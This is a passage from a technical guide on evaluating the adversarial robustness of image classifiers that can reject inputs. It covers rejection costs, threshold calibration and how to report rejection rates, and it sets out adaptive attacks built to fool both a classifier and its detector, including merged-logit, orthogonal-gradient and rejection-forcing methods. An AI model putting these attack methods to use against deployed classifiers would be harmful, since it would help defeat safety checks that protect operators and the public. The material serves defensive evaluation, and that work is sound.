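Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting a barely altered image is worse than rejecting a heavily altered one, because the classifier should be able to label a barely altered image correctly but a heavily altered one may be too hard. They therefore let the cost of a rejection, ℓ(r), depend on the size r of the perturbation. Rejecting a clean input costs 1, as much as a wrong answer, and the cost never rises as r grows. If the attacker can perturb an input so that the classifier accepts it and mislabels it, the loss on that input is 1. Otherwise, the loss is the cost of rejecting the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects, or zero if it rejects none. The total robust loss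 is the average over all inputs.

Different users will want different costs, so Chen and colleagues also define a score that does not depend on ℓ. They call it the robust error with rejection at α, where α is a fraction of the budget between 0 and 1:

robust error with rejection at α = (1/N) · Σ 1{f rejects some x′ within αε, or accepts and mislabels some x′ within ε}

A rejection counts as a failure if the perturbation is no larger than αε, and does not count if it is larger. A wrong answer on an accepted input counts as a failure for any perturbation up to ε. At α = 0, the only rejections that count are those of clean inputs, which gives robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection counts, which gives standard robust error. When plotted against α, the score can rise but never fall, and it is flat for a classifier that always answers.

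The total robust loss follows from this curve. Write s(α) for its height at α. For any cost that falls from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the full budget, without rising along the way,

total robust loss = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε)

The loss is a weighted average of the curve's heights, with the most weight where the cost falls fastest. If the cost falls in a straight line, the loss is the area under the curve. If the cost stays at 1 up to some fraction α₀ of the budget and then drops to 0, the loss is the height of the curve at α₀.

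In the 1,000-input example, the attacker can force rejections but not accepted errors on 300 of the inputs that the classifier labels correctly when clean. Suppose that the classifier first rejects 120 of them at a quarter of the budget and the other 180 at three quarters. The curve starts at 30%, rises to 42% at α = 0.25 and reaches 60% at α = 0.75. With a cost that falls in a straight line, the loss is 0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 42% + 0.25 × 60%, or 43.5%. Other costs give quite different results for the same classifier:

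| Cost of rejecting a perturbation of size r | Total robust loss |
|---|---|
| 1 for a clean input, otherwise 0 | 30.0% |
| (1 − r/ε)² | 37.9% |
| 1 up to half the budget, then 0 | 42.0% |
| 1 − r/ε | 43.5% |
| 1 for every rejection | 60.0% |

The choice of cost function can also change which defence scores best. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues' defence beat all five others when the cost was (1 − r/ε)⁴ but lost to four of them when it was 1 − r/ε.

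Chen and colleagues developed this approach partly because a model trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training rejected at least one change of 0.02 or less on 99.30% of MNIST test images. A change of 0.02 is a twentieth of the budget of 0.4, or about five of the 255 steps between black and white. The curve shows that the rejections begin suddenly. The error is 24.5% at α = 0 and 25.2% at α = 0.01, where the attacker can change each pixel by about one step, but it reaches 99.4% by α = 0.05. The total robust loss is 97.7% with a rejection cost that falls linearly, whereas a constant cost of 0.2 would give a loss of only about 39%.

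The lower figure is probably closer to most operators' actual costs. If a clerk reads the digits that the classifier rejects, the clerk's time costs the same however small the perturbation was. An attacker who wants rejections also has little reason to use a tiny perturbation when he could use a larger one, unless he is trying to avoid notice. The curve is more useful for finding faults in a classifier. A steep rise near α = 0 means the classifier rejects images almost identical to ones it labels correctly, which neither a constant cost nor the clean rejection rate would show.

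Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of rejection might depend on the input itself as well as the size of the perturbation. For a car, failing to read a stop sign is likely to matter more than failing to read a parking notice.

### Who should choose the cost

A constant cost c is the harm done by a rejection divided by the harm done by an accepted error. If a bank pays $2 for a clerk to check a doubtful cheque and loses $200 when it pays a forged one, c is 0.01. A system's operator can usually estimate these amounts better than the developer of a defence, who also has an interest in choosing a cost that makes the defence look good. Whoever chooses the cost should do so before seeing the results. Researchers with no particular use in mind can report the loss for a range of costs, or publish the whole curve.

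But operators may leave out harm to other people. During the San Francisco power cut, stopped cars blocked buses as well as the ambulance, and emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo's representatives later declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers the company had for each car. Without that number, outsiders can't easily estimate how quickly delays would grow in another emergency. When much of the harm falls on the public, there is a good case for a regulator to set the rejection cost, or at least to require the figures needed to estimate it.

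Some researchers think that rejecting perturbed inputs should carry no penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) note in *Playing it Safe* that in many safety-critical applications, abstaining on an adversarial example is less harmful than misclassifying it. This is a good reason to set c below 1, but it doesn't show that c should be 0.

A rejection cost of zero makes sense if only wrong answers can harm anyone. A scanner that automatically deletes suspicious files comes close to this, because the attacker loses his own file and nobody has to review it. Zero is no longer the right cost once people review the rejected files or other people's files are affected. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends doubtful apps to human reviewers. An attacker could hide a trigger in a code library that many developers use, and their harmless apps would then fill the review queue and delay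 everyone's updates.

Operators who can't put a number on the cost can set a limit instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the cost model with two alternatives. One sets a maximum error rate on accepted inputs and accepts as many inputs as possible. The other sets a minimum coverage and makes as few errors as possible. A minimum coverage is often easier to choose than a cost. For example, a bank probably knows how many cheques its clerks can review in a day. But if the bank measures coverage only on clean cheques, an attacker could still send the clerks far more than they can handle.

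## Setting the threshold and reporting how many clean inputs are rejected

Evaluators choose the share of clean inputs that the classifier may reject, such as the share of cheques a bank's clerks can review, and then find the threshold that produces it. They don't start from a fixed threshold because confidence scores run at different levels in different networks. At a threshold of 0.6, one network may reject almost nothing and another half of its inputs. Rescaling the scores to match the network's real accuracy makes little difference to which inputs are rejected at a given rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that such rescaling rarely changes the order of the scores, which determines which inputs the classifier rejects first.

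### Fixing the threshold before the attack

The evaluator first sets aside some clean inputs that are not used in training or the final test. A threshold set on training images would reject too many new images, because a network is usually more confident on images it was trained on. The evaluator then chooses the permitted rejection rate and which inputs it is a percentage of, runs the classifier on the held-out inputs, and sorts their certainty scores. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out inputs, the classifier labels 930 of them correctly, and it may reject 1% of those 930. That allows nine rejections, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the 930. The evaluator keeps this threshold fixed while measuring clean error and running every attack.

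Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on the last 1,000 images of each test set, attacked the first 1,000, and measured clean error on all but the last 1,000. They also tried interpolating the threshold from a curve of detection rates, but this distorted the results, especially when the permitted rejection rate was close to zero. Setting the threshold by sorting the scores avoids this distortion.

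Chen and colleagues used the same split. Their own defence has no certainty score, so they adjusted the size of the small change it makes to each image until it rejected the permitted share of clean images. The resulting sizes were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The same procedure works for any rejection rule with a setting that controls how readily it rejects inputs.

The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows the threshold. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A threshold fails the second condition because an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the score of each input they submit, see which ones the system rejects, and soon find the cut-off.

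### Keeping attacked inputs out of the calibration

An evaluator could instead choose the threshold that best separates clean inputs from attacked ones. This usually gives a better result, but because the threshold is fitted to one particular attack, using samples that a real defender wouldn't have in advance. Suppose that an attack produces wrong answers with scores of up to 0.65. A threshold of 0.66 stops all of them, so the detector looks perfect, but a longer run that reaches 0.70 gets through.

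Carlini and colleagues warn about the same mistake in training. A defence trained on the same attack used to test it can become tuned to that attack, so the test is likely to overstate its robustness.

Stutz and colleagues compare their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, with two detectors that had this kind of help. Each detector feeds statistics about an image into a small classifier, which the researchers trained separately for each type of attack. They acknowledge that this gave the detectors an advantage over their own method, whose threshold depended only on clean images. The detectors still did worse. On SVHN, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the detectors' conditional robust errors were 91.0% and 73.0%, compared with 39.1% for the researchers' method. If either detector had won, its advantage would have made the result hard to interpret.

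Choosing the permitted rate of clean rejections can also leak information about the attack into the threshold. An evaluator who tries 1%, 2% and 5% and reports only the one with the lowest robust error has tuned the threshold on attacked inputs. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting results for all three rates or by choosing one before the attacks begin.

### How much rejection researchers permit

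Stutz and colleagues let the classifier reject at most 1% of the clean inputs that it labels correctly. Chen and colleagues allow 1% of such inputs on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and apply these limits to every defence they compare. Some papers are far more lenient. Tramèr describes a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues whose results allow for rejecting up to 20% of clean images.

None of these numbers is derived from a theory. Stutz and colleagues argue that throwing away many correct answers is unacceptable, and that loosening the limit gains little. On SVHN, raising the limit from 1% to 5% reduced their method's conditional robust error only from 39.1% to 36.5%. But the same change helped much more in some of their other tests. The error fell from 11.9% to 6.3% on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, and from 23.0% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could alter at most ten values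 in an image. So a defence tested at 5% might have done much worse at 1%.

The right limit on clean rejections for a real system depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a service receives a million inputs a day and its reviewers can check 2,000, even a 1% limit is five times too high, because it allows 10,000 rejections. Researchers with no particular system in mind have good reason to use 1% or 5%, because readers can then compare their results with earlier ones.

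### Rejecting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In the 1,000-input example, the classifier rejects 6.0% of clean inputs. It rejects 30 of the 930 it would label correctly (3.2%) and 30 of the 70 it would mislabel (43%). A rule that rejected inputs at random would reject 6% of each group, so the certainty score helps identify mistakes.

Accuracy on accepted inputs, 95.7% (900 of 940), overstates how well this classifier performs. Adding the reject option reduced the share of all inputs it classifies correctly from 93.0% to 90.0%.

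Stutz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues limit rejections only among the inputs that the classifier would label correctly. Chen and colleagues are content for a defence to reject most of the inputs it would mislabel, which does not increase its robust error with detection.

The operator still has to deal with rejected inputs from both groups, and the total can be well above the limit. On CIFAR-10, the threshold cut the clean error of Stutz and colleagues' method from 10.1% of all images to 6.7% of accepted ones, and that of adversarial training from 16.6% to 15.5%. If each classifier rejected exactly 1% of the images it labelled correctly, these figures imply that the first also rejected about 37% of its mistakes and the second about 9%. The total clean rejection rates would then be roughly 4.6% and 2.3%. The first classifier would send a reviewer about twice as many clean images as the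 second under the same 1% limit, so a report should give the rate for each group as well as the total.

### Opposite meanings of the same rate

Stutz and colleagues write the 1% limit as a "99% true positive rate". Because they and Tramèr disagree about which inputs are the positives, all four rates swap names, not just the false positive rate:

| What happens | Name if clean inputs are positive (Stutz and colleagues) | Name if attacked inputs are positive (Tramèr) |
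|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts a clean input | True positive | True negative |
| Classifier rejects a clean input | False negative | False positive |
| Classifier accepts an attacked input | False positive | False negative |
| Classifier rejects an attacked input | True negative | True positive |

On MNIST, Tramèr gives the detector with the 20% allowance a false negative rate of at most 5% and a false positive rate of at most 20%, so it misses up to 5% of attacks and rejects up to 20% of clean images. A reader used to the other convention would think that it rejects up to 5% of clean images, a normal figure, and misses up to 20% of attacks. "95% true positive rate" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the classifier accepts 95% of clean inputs or that it catches 95% of attacks. Writing "rejects 1% of correctly labelled clean inputs" avoids the problem.

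### How far the real rate may be from the target

A small held-out set gives an imprecise threshold. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a 1% limit, the threshold depends on the ten or so lowest-scoring inputs, and another sample would contain a different ten. The standard deviation of a measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of inputs. Here it is about 0.31 percentage points, so the true rejection rate may be between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. For a 5% limit the range is about 3.6% to 6.4%, which is narrower relative to the limit.

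Rabanser and Papernot give a general bound on this kind of error. The bound is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of held-out inputs and δ is the chance that the bound fails. They recommend larger validation sets, though halving the bound takes four times as many inputs. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the range for a 1% limit narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

If 1% is a strict maximum, the evaluator has to choose a threshold that rejects less than 1% of the held-out inputs. A threshold that rejects ten of 1,000 has slightly over a 50% chance of rejecting more than 1% of new inputs. To reduce that chance to about 3%, the evaluator has to choose one that rejects no more than four.

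Chen and colleagues' results contain a likely example. They set the threshold for confidence-calibrated adversarial training on MNIST to reject 1% of correctly labelled held-out images, but the classifier rejected 1.82% of clean test images. Part of the difference arises because the second rate covers all clean test images, including those the network would mislabel. But Stutz and colleagues' version mislabelled only about 0.3% of clean digits. If Chen and colleagues' network was similar and rejected all its mistakes, it would still have rejected about 1.5% of correctly labelled images. That is high for a 1% target, but chance can produce a rate that high with 1,000 held-out images.

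A difference of half a point in the clean rejection rate can affect the robustness figure too. For adversarial training on SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1% to 2% lowered the conditional robust error from 56.0% to 53.7%. Two teams with identical networks and the same 1% limit could therefore get results a point or so apart because they set their thresholds on different held-out images. Evaluators already measure clean error on thousands of fresh images, so they can also report the rejection rate on those images next to the target. With 9,000 images, a measured rate near 1% is accurate to about 0.2 points.

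### False alarms when attacks are rare

Robustness tests attack every input, but a deployed system may see very few attacks. Most of its rejections are then false alarms, even if it rejects few clean inputs. If a million inputs include 100 attacks, a classifier that rejects 90 of the attacks and 5% of the clean inputs produces 90 real alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one rejection in 560 is an attack. If it rejected the same 90 attacks but only 1% of the clean inputs, about one rejection in 112 would be an attack.

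For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could reject only 90 clean inputs, or about 0.009%. Such a strict limit would probably let more attacks through. The evaluator also couldn't set it with 1,000 held-out inputs, because on average less than one would fall below the threshold. The evaluator would need about 110,000 held-out inputs for ten to fall below it.

Whether 50,000 false alarms are too many depends on the costs. If a clerk's check costs $2 and a forged cheque costs $200, the bank would spend about $100,000 on checks to save $18,000 on forgeries. But rejecting a clean cheque may still prevent an ordinary mistake. If half of the rejected clean cheques would have been misread, as in the 1,000-input example, the clerks also catch 25,000 misreadings, which could easily justify the expense. The bank needs the two rates from the previous calculation to work this out.

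Carlini and colleagues similarly note that any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes on attacked inputs are not very harmful. They also note that some systems may reject attacked inputs but must still answer on noisy ones. An evaluator of such a system should separately measure the rejection rate on noisy inputs that have not been attacked.

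### When the clean inputs change

All these calculations assume that future clean inputs resemble the held-out ones. Cameras, customers and software change, and the rejection rate changes with them.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, measured how closely rejections matched a monthly quota on Android apps collected over three years. They tested ten malware classifiers, some with several certainty scores or wrappers, making sixteen combinations. At the start of each month they reset the threshold to one that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. Over the 30 months they report, 400 apps was on average 11.7% of a month's arrivals, while the combinations' actual rejection rates averaged between 8.9% and 23.6%. Thirteen combinations rejected too few apps and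 three rejected too many. They also tried a threshold that never changed, which missed the quota by more than the one they reset each month.

The rejection rate depended on the choice of score even when the predictions were identical. One classifier rejected 12.7% of apps when its score measured the distance from typical examples of each class, and 23.6% when it used the network's confidence. Malware authors adapt to detection, so the apps may have changed faster than ordinary photographs would, but the apps were not deliberate attacks on these classifiers under a perturbation budget.

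The scores also became worse at picking out mistakes, so keeping the rejection rate on target would not have been enough. For one score, the chance that a wrong answer looked less certain than a right one fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, slightly worse than a coin toss. In nine of the sixteen combinations, rejection lowered the F1 score on the apps that the classifier accepted. An operator can monitor the rejection rate without true labels, but needs them to notice that the scores have become worse at picking out mistakes.

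Image classifiers show a similar decline. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested them on CIFAR-10 images with five increasing levels of corruption, and on cancer images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the images differed more from the training data, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering of the inputs would have achieved. The classifiers increasingly accepted wrong answers with high confidence.

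One response is to set a limit on the error rate among answered questions instead of on rejections. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Its method is designed to stay below the limit with high probability while answering as many questions as possible. After each change in the data, it can use a new batch of labelled examples to determine whether to update the model. Limiting errors is closer to what most operators care about, but this method requires correct labels soon after the data change.

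Regular resetting also conflicts with the rule that the threshold should stay fixed during a published test, so that readers can tell which classifier the attacks faced. If the deployed system will reset its threshold automatically, the resetting procedure is part of the defence, and the evaluator should attack it too. For example, suppose a system sets its threshold to reject the lowest-scoring 5% of recent inputs, without checking their labels. An attacker can submit enough meaningless images with very low scores to make up that 5%. The threshold then drops to just above those scores, and the system accepts almost everything else, including the real attack.

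## Building attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector

After fixing the threshold, the evaluator searches for perturbed inputs that the classifier accepts and mislabels. A weak search can make a poor defence look good, so the design of the attack matters as much as the choice of score.

### Why the true error may be higher

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits, and an attack can try only a tiny fraction of these images. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the input is robust, and the measured error is only a lower bound on the true error. Conditional robust error is a partial exception because its denominator also depends on what the attack finds.

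Random trials are a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it. Only a proof that no allowed perturbation works can put an upper bound on the error, and such proofs often require a network designed for them.

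An attack designed only to change the label gives an especially loose bound when the classifier can refuse to answer. The usual attack lowers the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Suppose a ten-class classifier rejects any input on which its confidence is below 60%, and two perturbed versions of an image lie within the budget. The first gets 1% for the true label and 11% for each of the other nine. The second gets 15% for the true label and 85% for a single wrong one. The usual attack favours the first because its true label has the lower probability, but the classifier rejects that version. The evaluator may therefore miss the second, which the classifier accepts and mislabels.

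Chen and colleagues measured this effect on SVHN, with a budget of 8/255, using their own defence on top of an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack, which is designed only to change the label, gave a robust error with detection of 35.8%. An attack that is also designed to get past the rejection rule gave 43.3%, and all their attacks together gave 44.2%.

### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, including all their parameters, and attacks them together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the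 exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and attacks it, hoping the same images will fool the real system. Carlini and Wagner simulated this case by giving half the training data to the attacker and the other half to the defender.

A zero-knowledge attack is a fixed attack, designed without regard to the defence. An attacker who knows more can use an adaptive attack, designed against the classifier and the rejection rule together.

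Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge attacker because a detector that fails this easy test will also fail harder ones. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse on it than people had believed. But passing the test is weak evidence of robustness. One detector caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, yet an adaptive attack succeeded against it every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average.

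Carlini and Wagner used the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an attacker who is unaware of them. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues reported that the pair regretted not having made this purpose explicit and asked other researchers not to cite their paper as support for testing at that level. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker.

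The limited-knowledge test can be useful to an operator who expects to keep the detector private. Carlini and Wagner consider it interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds, since otherwise those two attacks already give the answer. A general claim of robustness should assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, including of the threshold.

### Turning the detector into an extra class

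An attacker with perfect knowledge still needs a single quantity to optimise. Carlini and Wagner obtain one by merging the classifier and the detector into a function G. They start from the classifier's logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. Write Z_F(x)_i for the logit of class i, and Z_D(x) for the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the input. With N ordinary classes, the merged function is

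G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for i = 1, ..., N

G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Class N + 1 stands for rejection, and its logit is the classifier's highest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's score. Suppose a digit classifier's highest logit is 8, for "3". If the detector's score is 0.5, the rejection logit is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is higher than any digit's, so the input is rejected. If the score is −0.5, the rejection logit is 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the answer is "3". The formula works only if the highest logit is positive. If it isn't, the evaluator can make it positive by adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the classifier's probabilities.

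The attacker can now treat G as an ordinary classifier with N + 1 classes. To get the label k, Carlini and Wagner search for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_(i≠k) G(x′)_i − G(x′)_k , −κ )

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive while any other class, including rejection, scores higher than k. The constant κ sets how far k's score must exceed the others before the attack stops raising it, so a larger κ produces a more confident wrong answer. In the example, an attack aiming for "5" has to raise the logit of "5" above both the logit of "3" and the rejection score.

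The constant c balances the two terms, and its best value is roughly one divided by the slope of the second term. This is why Carlini and Wagner use logits and keep G "mostly linear". If they used probabilities, the slope would change enormously during the search. With two classes, a label whose logit trails by 10 has a probability of about 0.005%, and raising that logit slightly barely changes the probability. When the two logits are level, the same rise has about 5,500 times as much effect, so no single c would suit both situations. Logits don't have this problem, and G only multiplies a logit by the detector's score plus one. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look much more robust than it was.

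The formula for G assumes that the detector flags inputs with scores above zero. For any other threshold, such as 0.3, the evaluator should first subtract the threshold from Z_D, or the attack will target the wrong boundary. A network that already has an extra class for rejection needs no merging, because the attacker can apply the same search directly to its outputs.

### Raising confidence in a wrong label

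A confidence threshold allows a simpler attack, because the class probabilities determine both the label and whether the classifier accepts the input. Stutz and colleagues search for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest probability to any wrong label:

maximise max_(k≠y) f_k(x + δ)

Here f_k is the probability of class k and y is the true label. If a wrong label's probability reaches a threshold above 50%, every other label must have less than 50%, so the classifier accepts the input and mislabels it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to balance fooling the classifier against passing the detector. With a threshold below 50%, the evaluator also has to check that the wrong label has the highest probability.

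Maximum-confidence attacks are older than most work on deep networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), researchers had considered them before 2014, and such attacks suit security tests better than a search for the smallest change that alters the label. The smallest change leaves the input just across the boundary between two labels, where confidence tends to be low, so a threshold easily catches it.

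Stutz and colleagues note that Ian Goodfellow and others had also maximised confidence, but with targeted attacks, which push towards one chosen wrong label. The attack by Stutz and colleagues instead raises confidence in whichever wrong label is currently most likely. This takes fewer runs, but the attack can settle on a label too early. If "3" leads after a few steps, the attack may keep raising confidence in "3" even though "8" could have reached the threshold. Chen and colleagues avoid this by running the attack once for each wrong label and keeping the most confident result.

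The search procedure also matters. Stutz and colleagues apply a step only if it improves the objective, and otherwise reduce the step size. They add momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, and keep the best image found. They start the search from random points and once from the clean image. The clean start helps against their own training method, which spreads the network's confidence almost evenly across the classes for perturbations near the edge of the budget, so a search that starts there may find no clear direction to follow. About 200 steps were enough to attack networks with ordinary adversarial training, but attacking networks trained with their own method took up to 1,000.

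The evaluator should also attack inputs that the classifier already misclassifies. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing the predicted label. If the classifier mislabels a clean input but rejects it, raising the classifier's confidence is enough to create an accepted error. In the 1,000-input example, the classifier mislabels 30 of the 60 clean inputs it rejects.

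### When the classifier and detector pull in different directions

Many detectors compute a score that is separate from the class probabilities. The attacker then has two conditions to meet, and the traditional approach is to add them together. If L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker has chosen, and g is above zero when the detector flags the input, the attack minimises

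L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where λ sets how much the detector counts. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The search can push g far below zero while the classifier still gives the right label. Anything below zero would have satisfied the detector, so the attack has used up part of the perturbation budget for nothing. They call this "perturbation waste". It can happen the other way round too, with a very confident wrong label that the detector still flags.

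Tuning λ may not solve the problem. The right value depends on the successful image, which the attacker hasn't found yet. A value that works near the end of the search may be wrong at the start, and in the worst case no single value works throughout. The search can also stall if the change that most improves L is the opposite of the change that most improves g, because the two parts of the sum can then cancel.

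Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. One, the selective attack, works on one condition at a time. When the classifier doesn't give the attacker's chosen label, the next step reduces L and ignores the detector. When it does, the next step reduces g. But a step that reduces g may restore the correct label, and the following step then has to undo that change.

Their orthogonal attack tries to prevent this by removing from each step the part that affects the other condition. Let a be the direction that reduces L fastest and b the direction that reduces g fastest. While the label still needs changing, the attack moves along

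a − (a·b / b·b) b

and once the label has changed, it swaps a and b. Take a two-pixel image with a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1). A small step along a reduces L at a rate of 5 but increases g at a rate of 1. The adjusted direction is (1.5, 1.5), which reduces L at a rate of 4.5 and leaves g unchanged. This holds only for small steps, since both directions change as the image does.

An evaluator implementing this attack should follow Bryniarski and colleagues' description rather than their printed formula. In the usual notation, the formula subtracts the wrong projection, so the step still points along the classifier's gradient and still changes the detector's score. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which uses orthogonal steps to train detectors, prints the projection the same way.

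Neither remedy is always better, so an evaluator can run both attacks. Against one detector set to reject 5% of clean images, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the selective attack produced the chosen wrong label and passed the detector 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the orthogonal attack. Against another detector, set to reject half of clean images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective attack 51%. The orthogonal attack may do worse when a and b point in nearly opposite directions, because removing the conflict then leaves almost nothing of the step.

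These success rates are for attacks that aim at one wrong label chosen at random. Producing any wrong label is easier, so an attacker who is free to choose should do at least as well. But Carlini and colleagues warn that aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single attack with no target, so both are worth trying.

### Rejection rules without usable gradients

The attacks so far use gradients, which show which way to change each pixel. Some rejection rules round numbers, count things or run a search, and so provide no useful gradient. This can stop an attack without making the classifier any safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences relied on obscured gradients, and got around six of them completely and one partially.

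Chen and colleagues' defence, which rejects an input if a small change alters its label, is a good example. It looks for that change with a small attack of its own, taking 10 or 20 steps from each input x to a nearby image T(x). To get an accepted error, an attacker therefore needs both images to have the same wrong label. Chen and colleagues search for the x′ that maximises

log h_k(x′) + log h_k(T(x′))

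where h_k is the network's probability for the wrong label k. They repeat this for every wrong label and keep the best result.

The second term is difficult because its exact gradient depends on how T(x′) changes with each pixel of x′, and T has no formula that can be differentiated. Chen and colleagues use an approximation from *Obfuscated Gradients*. At each step of the attack, they run the defence exactly to find T(x′) and calculate the gradient of the network's output there. They then apply that gradient directly to x′, which amounts to replacing the matrix of derivatives of T with the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable because T(x′) is always close to x′, but the attack is slow because each step has to run the defence's own search.

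An attack that needs less computation ignores T and only raises the probability of a wrong label at x′. It relies on the defence's changes being too small to undo a confident mistake. On SVHN it did nearly as well, with a robust error of 42.5% compared with 43.3% for the attack that includes T. On MNIST the figures were 2.2% and 3.9%, a larger difference in relative terms. Including T may matter more on MNIST because the defence makes much larger changes to those images.

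Other detection rules require different attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector that counts how often certain differences between neighbouring pixels occur. They built a smooth version of the count, trained a substitute detector on it, and used the substitute's gradients to attack the original. If a rule involves randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend repeating each step with several random draws, so that the attack doesn't depend on one lucky outcome. They also recommend trying attacks that need only the classifier's outputs. These can take more than 100,000 queries, but they don't require the rule to have gradients.

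### Forcing a rejection needs a separate attack

If rejecting a perturbed input counts as a failure, the evaluator also has to search for perturbations that cause rejection. When the classifier rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, this is nearly the opposite of searching for accepted errors, because the attacker now wants every label to have low confidence. Chen and colleagues therefore run separate attacks on each input for accepted errors and for rejections.

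When the attack lowers the highest class probability, the class that holds it may change from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the maximum of the logits s_i with a smooth approximation,

(1/τ) · log Σ exp(τ · s_i)

which gets closer to the true maximum as τ grows. They use τ = 100. When several classes are nearly tied, the gradient then takes all of them into account instead of only the leader.

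Under standard robust error, rejections and wrong labels both count as failures. With a confidence threshold above 50%, the classifier gives the correct answer only if the true label's probability reaches the threshold, so an attack succeeds whenever it lowers that probability below the threshold. The usual attack does this, so it works well for standard robust error, even though it works badly for accepted errors.

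For the consistency-based defence, the best attack for forcing a rejection depended on the underlying network. The attack that searches for different labels at x′ and T(x′) missed most of the possible rejections in the MNIST test described earlier. Against a version trained with a different form of adversarial training, the same attack was the strongest of three, with a standard robust error of 99.6%. An evaluator who used only the best attack from one version on the other would have underestimated the error.

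Attacks that fail to change the label can still cause rejections. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven AI systems with a confidence threshold of 85%, below which a decision would go to a human reviewer. On four systems, attackers could change at most 4.9% of confident decisions while keeping the new answer above the threshold. On two others they could do this to about 20%, and on the last to nearly 90%. But even the failed attacks pushed between 66% and 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the threshold, enough to overwhelm the reviewers. Evaluators should therefore record the result of every run, including failed attacks.

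### Combining attacks and restarts

An attack's search can get stuck, so evaluators run several attacks, each from several starting points. The per-example worst case combines the runs by scoring each test input by the most damaging result from any of them. This is better than reporting the highest error rate of any single run. If one attack breaks images 1 to 20 out of 100 and another breaks images 11 to 30, each has a 20% success rate, but together they break 30% of the images. When the classifier declines below a confidence threshold, Stutz and colleagues keep the wrong answer with the highest confidence for each image.

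The difference can be large. On SVHN, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. The table gives the conditional robust error with the threshold set to reject 1% of correctly labelled clean images:

| Training method | Best single run | Next best run | Worst case for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
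| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

For adversarial training, one good run found nearly all the error that all the runs found together, which Carlini and colleagues say is often the case. For confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the best run missed about two fifths of that combined error. An evaluator with time for only one run would have measured a gap between the methods of 28.5 points instead of 16.9.

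Stutz and colleagues correctly conclude that their method is harder to crack. But 39.1% may be well below the true error, because different runs kept breaking different images, and further runs would probably break more. The 84 restarts were also a weaker test than they appear, because 50 of them used the usual attack, which only lowers the true label's probability.

Later results support this concern. Chen and colleagues trained a new network with the same method and set the threshold to reject 5% of correctly labelled clean images. On SVHN with a budget of 8/255, Stutz and colleagues' attack, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, gave a robust error with detection of 35.9%. Chen and colleagues' attack, which targets each wrong label separately and tries three step sizes, gave 54.7%. With twice the budget, the figures were 37.7% and 90.9%. The newer attack takes roughly three times as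 many steps per image, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better targeting and how much from the extra steps.

### When to stop

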